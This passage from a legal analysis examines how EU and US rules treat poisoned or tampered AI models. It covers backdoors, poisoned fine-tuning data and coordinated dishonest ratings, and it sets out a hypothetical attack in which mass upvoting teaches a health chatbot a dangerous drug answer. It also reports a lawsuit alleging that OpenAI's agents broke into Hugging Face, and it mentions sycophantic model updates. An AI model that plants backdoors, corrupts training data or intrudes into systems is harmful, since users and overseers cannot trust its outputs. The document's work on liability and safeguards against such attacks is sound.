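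The wording covers a dishonest employee less clearly. A member of the provider's own staff isn't obviously a "third party", and an engineer with permission to edit the weights isn't obviously "unauthorised". Sabotage also isn't the kind of accidental fault that paragraph 4 covers. The general duty to achieve appropriate cybersecurity would probably fill this gap. If the insurer is the provider and the employee works for the supplier, the employee clearly is a third party, so the answer could depend on whose name is on the product.

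#### Someone poisons the fine-tuning set

Poisoned fine-tuning data fits paragraph 5 best, because the list includes attacks on "the training data set". A contractor who writes bad examples for the insurer has permission to supply data but not to sabotage the tool, and the list covers attacks without specifying the attacker. Article 10 adds a duty to use training data that meets the Act's quality criteria, regardless of intent, so careless examples could also put the insurer in breach.

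The position is less clear if someone poisoned the supplier's shared model before the insurer rented it. If the insurer fine-tunes that model, it is a pre-trained component used in training, so the Act's definition of model poisoning fits exactly. If the insurer only sends it questions, the definition fits badly because the insurer does no training, and the general wording of paragraph 5 has to cover the attack.

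#### A user rates answers dishonestly

Now suppose that insurance brokers use the pricing tool and that it learns from their ratings of its estimates. One broker keeps approving too-low estimates for their own clients. The broker does this using only the rating button that the provider supplied, without breaking into any system.

Paragraph 5 seems to apply to the broker's ratings. The broker's permission to rate estimates doesn't extend to distorting prices, and the result is manipulated training data. Nolte and colleagues quote a widely used definition of a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and training on unchecked ratings fits that definition. A narrower reading would also leave out one of the few ways in which an ordinary user can poison a model. A provider could still reasonably argue that the paragraph doesn't apply,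 because the broker is an authorised user, the button works as designed, and honest ratings alter the tool's outputs too. The duty has not yet applied to anyone.

Paragraph 4 may also help. The broker rates the tool's outputs, and training turns those rated outputs into inputs, so the attack uses the loop that paragraph 4 regulates. If that paragraph covers only unintentional causes, the provider has to deal with brokers who honestly share a preference for low estimates, but not specifically with one who cheats. The same safeguards could help with both, such as limiting the ratings from each account or comparing estimates with later claims.

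It is also unclear whether the tool "continues to learn". Nolte and colleagues take this to mean online learning, in which a model keeps updating its weights as data arrives, as opposed to offline learning, in which it trains once on a fixed dataset. Offline models can also have feedback loops because their outputs change how users behave, and Nolte and colleagues think the general accuracy duty may require providers to address this. Collecting ratings for a month, then training and releasing a new version, falls between the two. OpenAI trained its sycophantic GPT-4o update in roughly this way, so the uncertainty affects a common way of using feedback, although ChatGPT, as a general assistant, is not normally a high-risk system.

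### How much protection is enough?

According to Nolte and colleagues, Article 15 requires a level of protection appropriate to the system's purpose and the state of the art, and the Act accepts some remaining risk. A provider may therefore have complied even if a backdoor with a secret trigger gets past well-chosen safeguards. Compliance would be harder to argue for a provider that loaded unsigned weights or never screened outside data, since signature checks and data screening are well-known safeguards.

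The standard for accidents appears to be higher than the one for attacks, because a system must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attackers. Nolte and colleagues suggest the standards differ because a provider has more control over its own mistakes. This is sensible, but the distinction will be hard to apply in the first days of an incident, when nobody knows whether bad training examples came from carelessness or sabotage.

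Paragraph 5 of the Act, which covers attacks, mentions only technical measures, whereas paragraph 4 requires both technical and organisational ones. Two-person approval of changes to the weights is an organisational measure, although a release system can enforce it technically. Nolte and colleagues point out that other EU laws on data protection and network security explicitly require both kinds of measure. They are unsure whether the term "cybersecurity" already covers organisational measures or the Act leaves them optional.

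The terms "consistently" and "model flaws" also lack a settled meaning. A system must perform consistently, which engineers could measure by how much its accuracy varies over time, but the Act sets no limit on the variation. Machine learning has no established equivalent for "model flaws". Nolte and colleagues would limit the term to flaws that let someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability, and a planted backdoor would seem to qualify.

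Technical standards should eventually settle some of this. Once the Commission accepts a standard, authorities presume that providers who follow it comply with the Act. But if the standards remain vague about feedback and retraining, each provider will have to argue that its own safeguards are good enough.

### Monitoring after release

A later update may poison a system that passed its tests at release, so the Act also requires providers to keep checking. Article 72, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*, requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. The provider uses this data to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, and must have a written monitoring plan. The Act's preamble, also reproduced by the Institute, calls monitoring "key" to dealing with the risks of systems that continue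 to learn.

A provider that rents its model will find this duty hard to fulfil. The insurer can compare the pricing tool's estimates with later claims and test for a changed model, but it can't examine the supplier's release records. Article 72 lets the insurer use data from other sources, but doesn't itself oblige the supplier to hand over its logs.

Where relevant, monitoring must also cover interactions with other AI systems. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, shows why with a hypothetical hospital. One system gives each patient a risk score before surgery. Another uses the score to advise on anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide when to warn staff that a patient is getting worse. The provider of the first system retrains it on data from newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. But the same score now means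 something different, so the warning system may miss patients in danger even though nobody has changed it. An insurer's pricing tool can have the same problem if it runs on a rented model, because an update that improves the model's general answers can stop the tool's instructions and thresholds from working as intended.

Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A poisoned pricing tool could qualify if it discriminated against disabled people, but probably not if it only gave a few customers the wrong price. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that this reporting duty starts on the same 2027 and 2028 dates as the other high-risk rules.

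### When does an update need a new assessment?

Before a high-risk system goes into service, its provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page.

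For most of the listed uses, including insurance pricing, the provider does the assessment itself. When it repeats the assessment, the provider must still check and document the changed system, but there may be no independent check for poisoning.

The threshold is uncertain. *Recital 128*, in the Act's preamble, refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Almost any change to a model's weights could meet that description. The Act's definition is narrower because it requires an actual effect on compliance. Recitals help to interpret the law but aren't binding.

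CERRE applies the idea to a tool that ranks job applicants. Using the tool to judge existing employees for promotion, with new kinds of data and video analysis, would probably be a substantial modification. It is less clear whether the term covers retraining the tool on the latest year of applications, which might change how it treats different groups, or replacing its underlying general-purpose model with a newer version that significantly changes its accuracy. The answer depends largely on which changes the first assessment anticipated.

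Renting the model makes this harder, because the supplier can change the insurer's high-risk tool without telling the insurer. If the change affects compliance, the insurer may need a new assessment without knowing it. Pinning the model version would give the insurer time to assess a new version before using it.

#### Changes planned in advance

For a system that continues to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment are not substantial modifications. CERRE points out that providers can therefore choose how broad to make the plan. A broader plan allows more updates without reassessment.

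The exception saves work, but it can let a poisoned update through. Suppose the insurer plans to retrain its tool every month and release the new version if its overall accuracy stays above 90%. A backdoor that affects only estimates for clients of one dishonest broker would barely change that figure, so the update would look like a planned change and would not prompt a new assessment. The insurer would still have its duties under Article 15, so a careful plan would include data records, separate tests for small groups and a way to return to the last clean version.

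The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar idea for medical devices. Under a 2022 change in the law, it can approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. FDA guidance recommends that the plan describe the changes, set out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The testing protocol should cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of updates.

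A regulator reads the plan before the manufacturer relies on it, which is the main advantage over the EU's procedure for most listed uses. The difference is smaller for AI medical devices, which often need an outside assessment in the EU too. Neither regulator can catch a poisoned update through the plan alone if the approved tests would miss it.

### When does a customer become the provider?

A customer can take on a provider's duties without building an AI model. Under Article 25(1), which the European Commission's *Article 25* page gives in full, this happens in three situations:

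- The customer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The last one matters most to companies that rent general-purpose systems. CERRE gives the example of a company that adapts one with its own instructions and software to filter job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it hasn't changed any of the model's weights. The insurer would be in the same position if it turned a general assistant into a tool for pricing health cover.

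The boundary is less clear when staff use a general assistant informally. An HR employee may ask it to summarise one CV and later to compare ten candidates. CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series and have an interest in where the threshold is set, but the problem is real. CERRE also asks who is responsible when an AI agent ends up performing a high-risk task that nobody assigned to it.

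When a customer becomes the provider of a system, the original provider loses that role but still has to cooperate. The 2026 amendments specify that the original provider must supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation. For a customer worried about poisoning, this could include the results of the supplier's backdoor tests. The amendments also allow authorities to impose fines for breaches of this duty.

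A provider can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. However, according to datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service doesn't keep the provider's own system out of the high-risk category if the provider's marketing or examples promote those uses.

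Article 25 was not written with remote updates in mind. Read literally, it might make a supplier the provider of the insurer's pricing tool if the supplier's update substantially modified the tool, because the article includes any "third-party" that makes such a modification. An intruder who altered the weights might become the provider for the same reason. Authorities are unlikely to apply the article to intruders, since it would be absurd to relieve the insurer of its duties and give them to a criminal. Whether the supplier becomes the provider is a more serious question, and the forthcoming guidelines need to resolve it.

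### The duty to secure powerful models

Article 55 directly requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to protect those models. These are models powerful enough to cause serious harm on a large scale, and the Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The duty matters to the insurer whether or not its own tool is high-risk, because the pricing tool and the household assistant both run on the same protected model.

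The developer must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* shows. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115* adds that this protection should, if appropriate, last for the model's whole lifecycle. An intruder's edit to the live weights therefore falls within the duty. Nolte and colleagues infer that the duty also covers attacks such as data poisoning, because the recital lists cyberattacks among the threats.

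The cybersecurity duty doesn't cover accidental degradation. The GPT-4o update and the three faults that damaged Claude's answers in 2025 didn't involve an attacker, so the decline in service alone would not have breached that duty. Nolte and colleagues found no requirement for general-purpose models that matches the robustness duty in Article 15. A developer also has to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but an ordinary fall in quality may be far too minor to count as one. Models below the systemic-risk level have neither a robustness nor a cybersecurity duty under these provisions.

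The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. A customer that fine-tunes a rented model doesn't normally take on these duties. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models suggest that a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Training the insurer's small adapter would use a tiny fraction of that.

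#### Theft or tampering?

Developers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with Article 55. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* page describes the code as an adequate tool for this purpose. Its security commitment focuses on unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft of the model.

Some of the measures also protect against tampering. Signatories agree to control and monitor access to the weights, vet people who could read or change them, and check training data for signs of tampering. Strict access control makes the weight files harder to replace as well as to copy.

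One exemption shows that the code was written mainly to prevent theft. A model doesn't need this protection if it is less capable than another model whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief could get a better model for free, but not for tampering, since corrupting a weaker model can still harm everyone who uses it. The code therefore gives the insurer some protection against poisoned weights, but a supplier could follow it closely and still omit useful safeguards. Article 55 has no such exemption, so a developer of a systemic-risk model still has to provide adequate protection.

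### Does the Cyber Resilience Act cover hosted models?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates the security of hardware and software products, and covers some hosted services. It includes remote processing that a product needs in order to perform one of its functions, if the product's manufacturer designed the remote software or is responsible for its development. If a company sells a phone app that depends on its own hosted model, the model's server would probably count as part of the product.

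A model that customers reach only through a website or a programming interface is generally outside the Act, because it doesn't support a separate product. If the insurer sells an app that uses another company's model, the model's server may fall outside the definition even though the app depends on it, because the insurer didn't design the model's software and may not be responsible for its development. Cloud companies may instead have security duties under another EU law, the NIS 2 Directive, which requires technical and organisational measures.

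Under the 2026 amendments, a high-risk AI system that comes under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets the conditions in that act counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but the manufacturer must still show that it has achieved the protection Article 15 requires. The separate duties on robustness and feedback loops still apply.

Most of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, but its duties to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents began on 11 September 2026.

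### Rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal law equivalent to Article 15. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Commission has used it against companies with poor data security or false security claims. Section 5 could apply if a supplier promised to keep customers on a fixed, signed model and then secretly changed it. It doesn't explicitly require suppliers to sign model files, screen ratings or keep a clean version of the model.

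Federal rules are more specific in some industries. The manufacturer of an internet-connected medical device must give the FDA a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses after the device goes on sale. These duties fall on the manufacturer, so a company that rents the manufacturer a language model may be affected only through their contract.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the subject. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the fullest duties. They must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties. This wording is clearer than the EU's because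 it names modification as well as theft and expressly includes insiders.

It is less clear whether "unreleased" includes the weights of a model that the public can use but not download. It should, if releasing weights means publishing them, and that reading would protect a hosted service. The Californian law also sets a high threshold for reporting tampering. Unauthorised changes to the weights count as a critical safety incident only if they lead to death or injury, so a developer wouldn't have to report a backdoor that merely cheated policyholders.

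### What is binding and what is guidance?

The Commission has to issue guidelines on several of the disputed terms, but most of the relevant ones were still in preparation in mid-2026. It published a draft on reporting serious incidents in September 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025). *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (European Commission, 2026) followed on 19 May 2026. This second draft covers only whether a system is high-risk, not what its provider must then do (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026).

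In June 2026, CERRE said the guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain were still in development. Guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first high-risk duties apply. Even the final guidelines will only give the Commission's interpretation of the law, and courts can disagree with it.

Most of these rules either don't apply to the household assistant or leave the choice of safeguards to the supplier. In the EU, the main binding AI-specific duty to protect the assistant's model comes from Article 55, which applies only if the model has systemic risk.

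| Rule | Who has to follow it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 15 and 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Binding now, with extra time for older models |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Voluntary |
| Commission guidelines on the AI Act | Nobody directly | Guidance |
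| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of covered products | Reporting duties binding now, most others from December 2027 |
| FDA change plans | Device manufacturers that choose to use one | The approved plan sets the limits; the advice on writing it is guidance |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, Section 5 | Most US businesses | Binding now, but not specific to AI |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers of the largest models | Binding now |
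| UK code of practice and ETSI standard | Organisations that adopt them | Voluntary |

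## Who is liable when a corrupted AI service causes harm?

A regulator can fine a supplier for poor security, but an injured user needs a claim under liability law to get compensation. In the EU, the most important new basis for such claims is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It imposes strict liability, which means a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by its defective products even if the manufacturer was not careless.

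The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so as of early December no court had applied it. The original text covered products released after 9 December, while the 1985 directive remains in force only for products released before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product released on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May by changing the date to 8 December.

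### An injured user

Suppose that in 2027 a European company launches a health-advice service. It rents the language model from a supplier that retrains it every month on users' ratings. Someone with a few hundred accounts keeps upvoting answers that falsely tell people on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, that they can safely take ibuprofen. The combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. The next update makes the model more likely to give the false answer. A woman on warfarin asks about her sore back, takes ibuprofen as the service suggests, and ends up in hospital with internal bleeding.

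The case is invented. Hillel and colleagues made this kind of attack work only in small open-weight models, and it worked much better in some subjects than in others.

### Is a hosted model a product?

The 1985 directive left it unclear whether software was a product. The European Union's new directive covers software, including AI systems. According to its preamble, this applies whether the software is on the user's device or on a supplier's servers.

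Information is not a product, though, and the health company may argue that a sentence about ibuprofen is information. In the 2021 *Krone* case, a newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product under the old directive. The woman could reply that running software, rather than a person, produced the sentence she read, and that the preamble to the new directive describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". Her argument seems stronger, since the directive would otherwise do little about AI systems that only produce text, but the courts will have to decide.

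Both companies could have to pay. The health company is a manufacturer because it sells the service under its own name, and the supplier is the manufacturer of a component, the model. The woman can claim the full amount from either, and whichever pays can try to recover money from the other. This is hard on the health company, which couldn't inspect the update, but the directive treats the updates as within the company's control because it agreed to let the supplier make them.

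A supplier can avoid liability if the fault lay in the health company's design or instructions, but that exception wouldn't cover a model that learned a falsehood from ratings. Developers who release open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt. If the health company had built its service on a model released this way, the company would be liable for the model's defects.

### What makes the service defective?

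Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large can expect, not what a particular user hoped for.

One false answer may not be enough to show that the service is defective, because language models make mistakes without any attacker and most people know it. How the company presents the service also matters, since people can expect more from a service sold for health advice than from a general chatbot. A warning at the bottom of the screen that answers may be wrong would not free the company from liability, because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

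The court must also consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. Weak cybersecurity can also make a product defective. If the manufacturer broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, the court will presume a defect.

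The woman would therefore do best to challenge the service's design. The service let unverified accounts influence what it told patients about medicines, and she can argue that nobody expects a health service to do that. She then doesn't have to identify the dishonest ratings or the person behind them.

If the supplier restores the old model the next day, the repair does not by itself prove that the poisoned version was defective. This rule is sensible because a supplier might otherwise delay the repair to avoid creating evidence against itself.

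### How does the user prove it?

The woman has to prove the defect, her injury and the causal link between them. Her medical records show the injury, and a saved copy of the conversation shows what she read, but all the evidence about the update is on the supplier's computers.

Once her claim is plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. She could ask for the test results for the update, the ratings on answers about warfarin, and the records of who gave them. The court can require the supplier to compile this material into a form she can understand, but must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate. It can also protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read the documents. If a defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes its product was defective.

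She should probably sue both companies. The directive's disclosure duty falls on defendants, and national law decides what evidence she can get from anyone else. If she sued only the health company, it could truthfully say that it has no training records.

The duty also covers only evidence that exists, so a supplier that never recorded where its ratings came from has nothing to hand over. The preamble partly deals with this by extending the presumption of a defect to products that lack logging required by law. Where no law requires the logs, a supplier that didn't keep them may still be better off in court than one that did.

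#### Did the bad answer cause the bleeding?

People on warfarin sometimes bleed without taking ibuprofen. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in 1,000 has a serious bleed in a given month without ibuprofen and 3 in 1,000 do with it. The chance that ibuprofen caused a particular bleed in someone who took both is then:

(risk with ibuprofen − risk without it) / risk with ibuprofen = (3 − 1) / 3, or about 67%

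Some national courts demand a higher probability than that. The directive helps her because once she proves the defect, the court presumes causation if the injury is of a kind that the defect typically causes. A doctor would expect bleeding in someone who followed this advice. The companies can still rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that she had been taking ibuprofen for weeks before she asked.

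Another presumption applies when proof is excessively difficult, in particular because of technical complexity. The preamble gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. She would still have to show that a defect was likely, or that it likely caused her injury, and the companies could contest both that likelihood and the difficulty of proof.

### Does the attacker's guilt excuse the supplier?

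The companies cannot reduce their liability by blaming the attacker, because under Article 13 a manufacturer's liability stays the same when a defect and another person's act together cause the damage. The preamble's example is a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability.

This rule applies only if the product was defective. In the preamble's example, a vulnerability makes a product less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A determined criminal can also break into a service that meets that standard, so the woman has to show more than a successful attack.

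Her own carelessness can reduce the award. If her doctor had told her never to take ibuprofen and she ignored the warning because a chatbot disagreed, the companies would raise that in their defense.

### Can the supplier say the defect came later?

A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after it released the product. For example, the maker of a safe kettle isn't liable if a shop later damages it. Article 11 removes this defence when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates, and the supplier of a hosted model always can. Because the supplier released the poisoned update, it can't escape liability by showing that the original model was fine.

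Liability is a little harder to establish for poisoning in the strict sense, such as when an intruder replaces the weights on the live server. The supplier could still update the weights, which meets the definition of control. But the preamble describes software as within the manufacturer's control when the manufacturer supplied or authorised it, and nobody authorised the intruder's weights. An injured user could avoid this problem by relying on a different defect, the weak protection that let the intruder in, which existed before the break-in.

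#### The limits of scientific knowledge

A supplier can also avoid liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible to anyone. The supplier's own ignorance is irrelevant. The relevant period includes the whole time the product was under the manufacturer's control, so new research can weaken the defence while a hosted model is in service. But the article also gives the date of release as an alternative, so a supplier may argue that only knowledge on that date counts.

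The defence looks weak in the warfarin case, because *LLM Hypnosis* described the attack in 2025 and a supplier can test what its model tells people about common medicines. If the model instead had a backdoor with a secret trigger, the supplier could cite research on backdoors that no efficient test can find just by questioning the model, and argue that the defect was undiscoverable. The user would answer that the defect was the supplier's failure to check who wrote its training data, a failure anyone could have discovered. The result may depend on which description of the defect the court accepts.

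### Is an updated model a new product?

Suppose the supplier had released the model, and the health company had launched its service, in March 2026. If the service still counts as the March product when the woman is injured in 2027, the old directive governs her claim, and she again has to argue that software is a product.

An update makes a difference if it is a substantial modification. The modified product then counts as placed on the market when the modification happens, and the preamble applies this to continuous learning as well as to ordinary updates. Product safety law sets the threshold where it has one. Otherwise, a modification is substantial only if it meets both of these conditions:

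- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

The poisoned update clearly increases the risk. It is less clear whether it changes the product's performance, because the supplier can point out that the model answers almost every other question as before. The supplier might also argue that it foresaw the change because its risk assessment mentioned poisoned ratings, but that argument is weak, since foreseeing an attack isn't the same as planning for the service to give dangerous advice. Still, a new version number alone does not make a new product, and many harmless updates won't count as one.

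The answer also affects time limits. A claimant has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Her right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product's release, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts that period. For hosted models, which suppliers often retire within a few years, the choice between the old and new directives will probably matter more at first than these time limits.

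### Which losses are left out?

Only natural persons, meaning human beings, can be injured persons under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The woman's medical costs and lost wages | Yes |
| Psychological harm that a doctor recognises | Yes |
| Her pain and suffering | Only if national law allows it |
| Private files that a corrupted AI agent destroys | Yes, unless she can restore them at no cost |
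| Money a policyholder loses after a false promise of insurance cover | No, because it is purely financial |
| Discrimination by a poisoned pricing tool | Not by itself |
| The health company's lost profit and damaged work files | No |

If a poisoned update drives away the household insurer's customers, the insurer cannot claim under these rules and has to rely on its contract with the supplier or on other national law. A health insurer that paid the woman's hospital bill may be able to claim, because an organisation that has legally taken over an injured person's claim can bring it.

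Neither company can use its terms of service to exclude or cap what it owes an injured person. National law can't cap that amount either. Businesses can generally agree on caps and indemnities between themselves, but these don't reduce the woman's claim.

### Are the member states ready?

EU countries must write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. In September, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers writing on a blog about defending product claims, counted three countries that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's bill had not reached parliament by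 4 December.

The delay matters because a person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Without the national law, the woman would have to sue under the old rules, though judges must interpret them in line with the directive as far as they can.

The new laws will also differ between countries. Finland's draft leaves out the defence based on scientific knowledge, while nine other countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, keep it in some form, according to the law firm Covington (2025). Finland and Sweden also propose to drop "excessive" from the presumption about excessive difficulties, which could make the presumption easier for claimants to use. Lanphear and colleagues doubt that the directive permits this change.

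### What could an injured user claim in the United States?

An American user would normally sue under state law for negligence, product liability, or both. In a negligence claim, she has to show that the supplier owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her injury. If the supplier had capped the number of ratings per account, screened the ratings and tested the update on medical questions, it might therefore win even though its model gave the dangerous answer.

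The supplier could also argue that it couldn't foresee a stranger's crime. In a suit over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI makes the related argument that it had no way of knowing about the shooter's plans and was not obliged to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That suit concerns the alleged use of a chatbot rather than its corruption. Poisoning should be easier to foresee, because researchers have published the method and standards bodies tell suppliers to guard against it.

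#### Product claims against chatbots

Under strict product liability, an injured person would not have to prove carelessness, but she would have to persuade the court that the service is a product. The leading ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son after he had used the company's chatbots. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that the company argued software is not a tangible good. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let the product claims proceed. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025), the court treated the app as a product where the defect arose from the app's design, not from ideas or expressions within it.

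The distinction between expression and design choices could help a victim of model poisoning. The false answer about ibuprofen looks like an expression, but the decision to train on unchecked ratings is a design choice. She could also name a safer alternative, such as not training on ratings of medical answers. Naming an alternative can be difficult in other chatbot cases, because nobody can explain precisely why a model chose particular words.

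However, *Garcia* is weak precedent because the judge ruled before trial and the parties later settled. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* concludes that courts have not adopted a general theory of duty or defect for generative AI.

More decisions may come from California, where a court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes claims that ChatGPT's "sycophantic design" reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings, which sets up an argument that it isn't a product. AI companies may also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from claims over content that other people provide. That defense seems weak for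 feedback poisoning, because the attacker only rates text that the model generates. It might be stronger if the model repeated a false document that someone had planted.

The closest real parallel to the warfarin case is a Florida pastor's suit against OpenAI, reported in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He alleges that ChatGPT's bad medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. Like *Garcia* and the coordinated cases, his suit concerns how a company built its chatbot. None of these cases involves an outsider who corrupted the chatbot, so none settles how a court would divide responsibility between a supplier and an attacker.

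California's attorney general is testing a different claim about inadequate safeguards. The state sued OpenAI in November 2026 after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an attack the state called "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The suit relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the safeguards were inadequate. The case also differs from poisoning because OpenAI's agents carried out the attack rather than being its target.

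### Should a supplier pay for a criminal's act?

The practical case for strict liability is that somebody has to bear the loss, and the attacker often can't be found or can't pay. The woman could do nothing to protect the model, while the supplier could do a good deal and can spread the cost across its customers. Under a negligence rule, she would also have to find out which precaution the supplier failed to take, without being able to see inside the company. In the directive's preamble, the European Union asserts more than it argues that liability without fault is the "sole means" of sharing the risks of modern technology fairly.

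Strict liability can also change what suppliers choose to do. Suppose that training on medical ratings earns a supplier €400,000 a year. Without screening, there is a 3% chance each year of an attack that does €50 million of harm. Screening costs €100,000 and cuts the chance to 1%. The expected harm falls from €1.5 million to €500,000, so a reasonable supplier pays for screening.

Under a negligence rule, the supplier has then done enough to avoid liability. It keeps €300,000, and users bear the remaining €500,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the supplier must pay for that harm and expects to lose €200,000, so it stops training on medical ratings. Stopping is the better outcome if the supplier's €400,000 is the whole benefit of the training.

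But if the ratings also improve the service's answers, and users value this at €300,000 more than they pay, the total benefit is €700,000 against €600,000 in costs and expected harm. Strict liability would then stop something worthwhile. Suppliers of medical tools could plausibly be in this position, because a patient who avoids a serious illness gains far more than the price of a subscription.

Opponents can add that the supplier is also a victim, and that a careful company hacked by a skilled criminal may face the same kind of claim as one that neglected security. Insurance may be hard to get, since one poisoned update could injure thousands of people at once. Businesses also worry about the rules of proof. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance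 on the presumptions of defect and causation.

The directive answers part of this criticism because it doesn't make suppliers pay for every attack. The user must still establish a defect, though a presumption may help. That seems fair for feedback poisoning, where the supplier chose to let strangers influence its model. It is harder to defend when a contractor hides a backdoor that no known method could have found. In Germany, the supplier might then avoid liability by showing that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered, and the injured person would bear the loss. Finland's draft law would not allow that defence.

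## What should the contract between supplier and customer say?

Product liability law compensates injured people, so the household insurer must rely mainly on its contract to recover its own losses. A good contract could also make the supplier keep records, warn of updates and undo bad ones. The standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic provide little of this.

### What do standard terms promise?

The table compares OpenAI's standard business agreement of May 2025 with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*.

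| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Follows a published list of security measures and supplies an audit report once a year on request | Protects the customer's confidential information with at least reasonable care |
| Changes to the service | Emails the customer if an update materially reduces what the service can do; the customer then has five business days to give 30 days' notice of leaving | No promise to give notice when a model changes |
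| Training on customers' content | Only if the customer agrees | Only if the customer opts in |
| Warranty | The service will match its documentation in all material respects | None about how the service performs |
| Cap on liability | The previous 12 months' fees, with exceptions such as gross negligence | The previous 12 months' fees, except for indemnities |
| Indemnity for the customer | Claims that the service infringes intellectual property | The same |

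OpenAI has since updated its agreement. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, reports that the version dated 1 January 2026 keeps the customer's right to leave, the exclusion of indirect losses and the 12-month cap.

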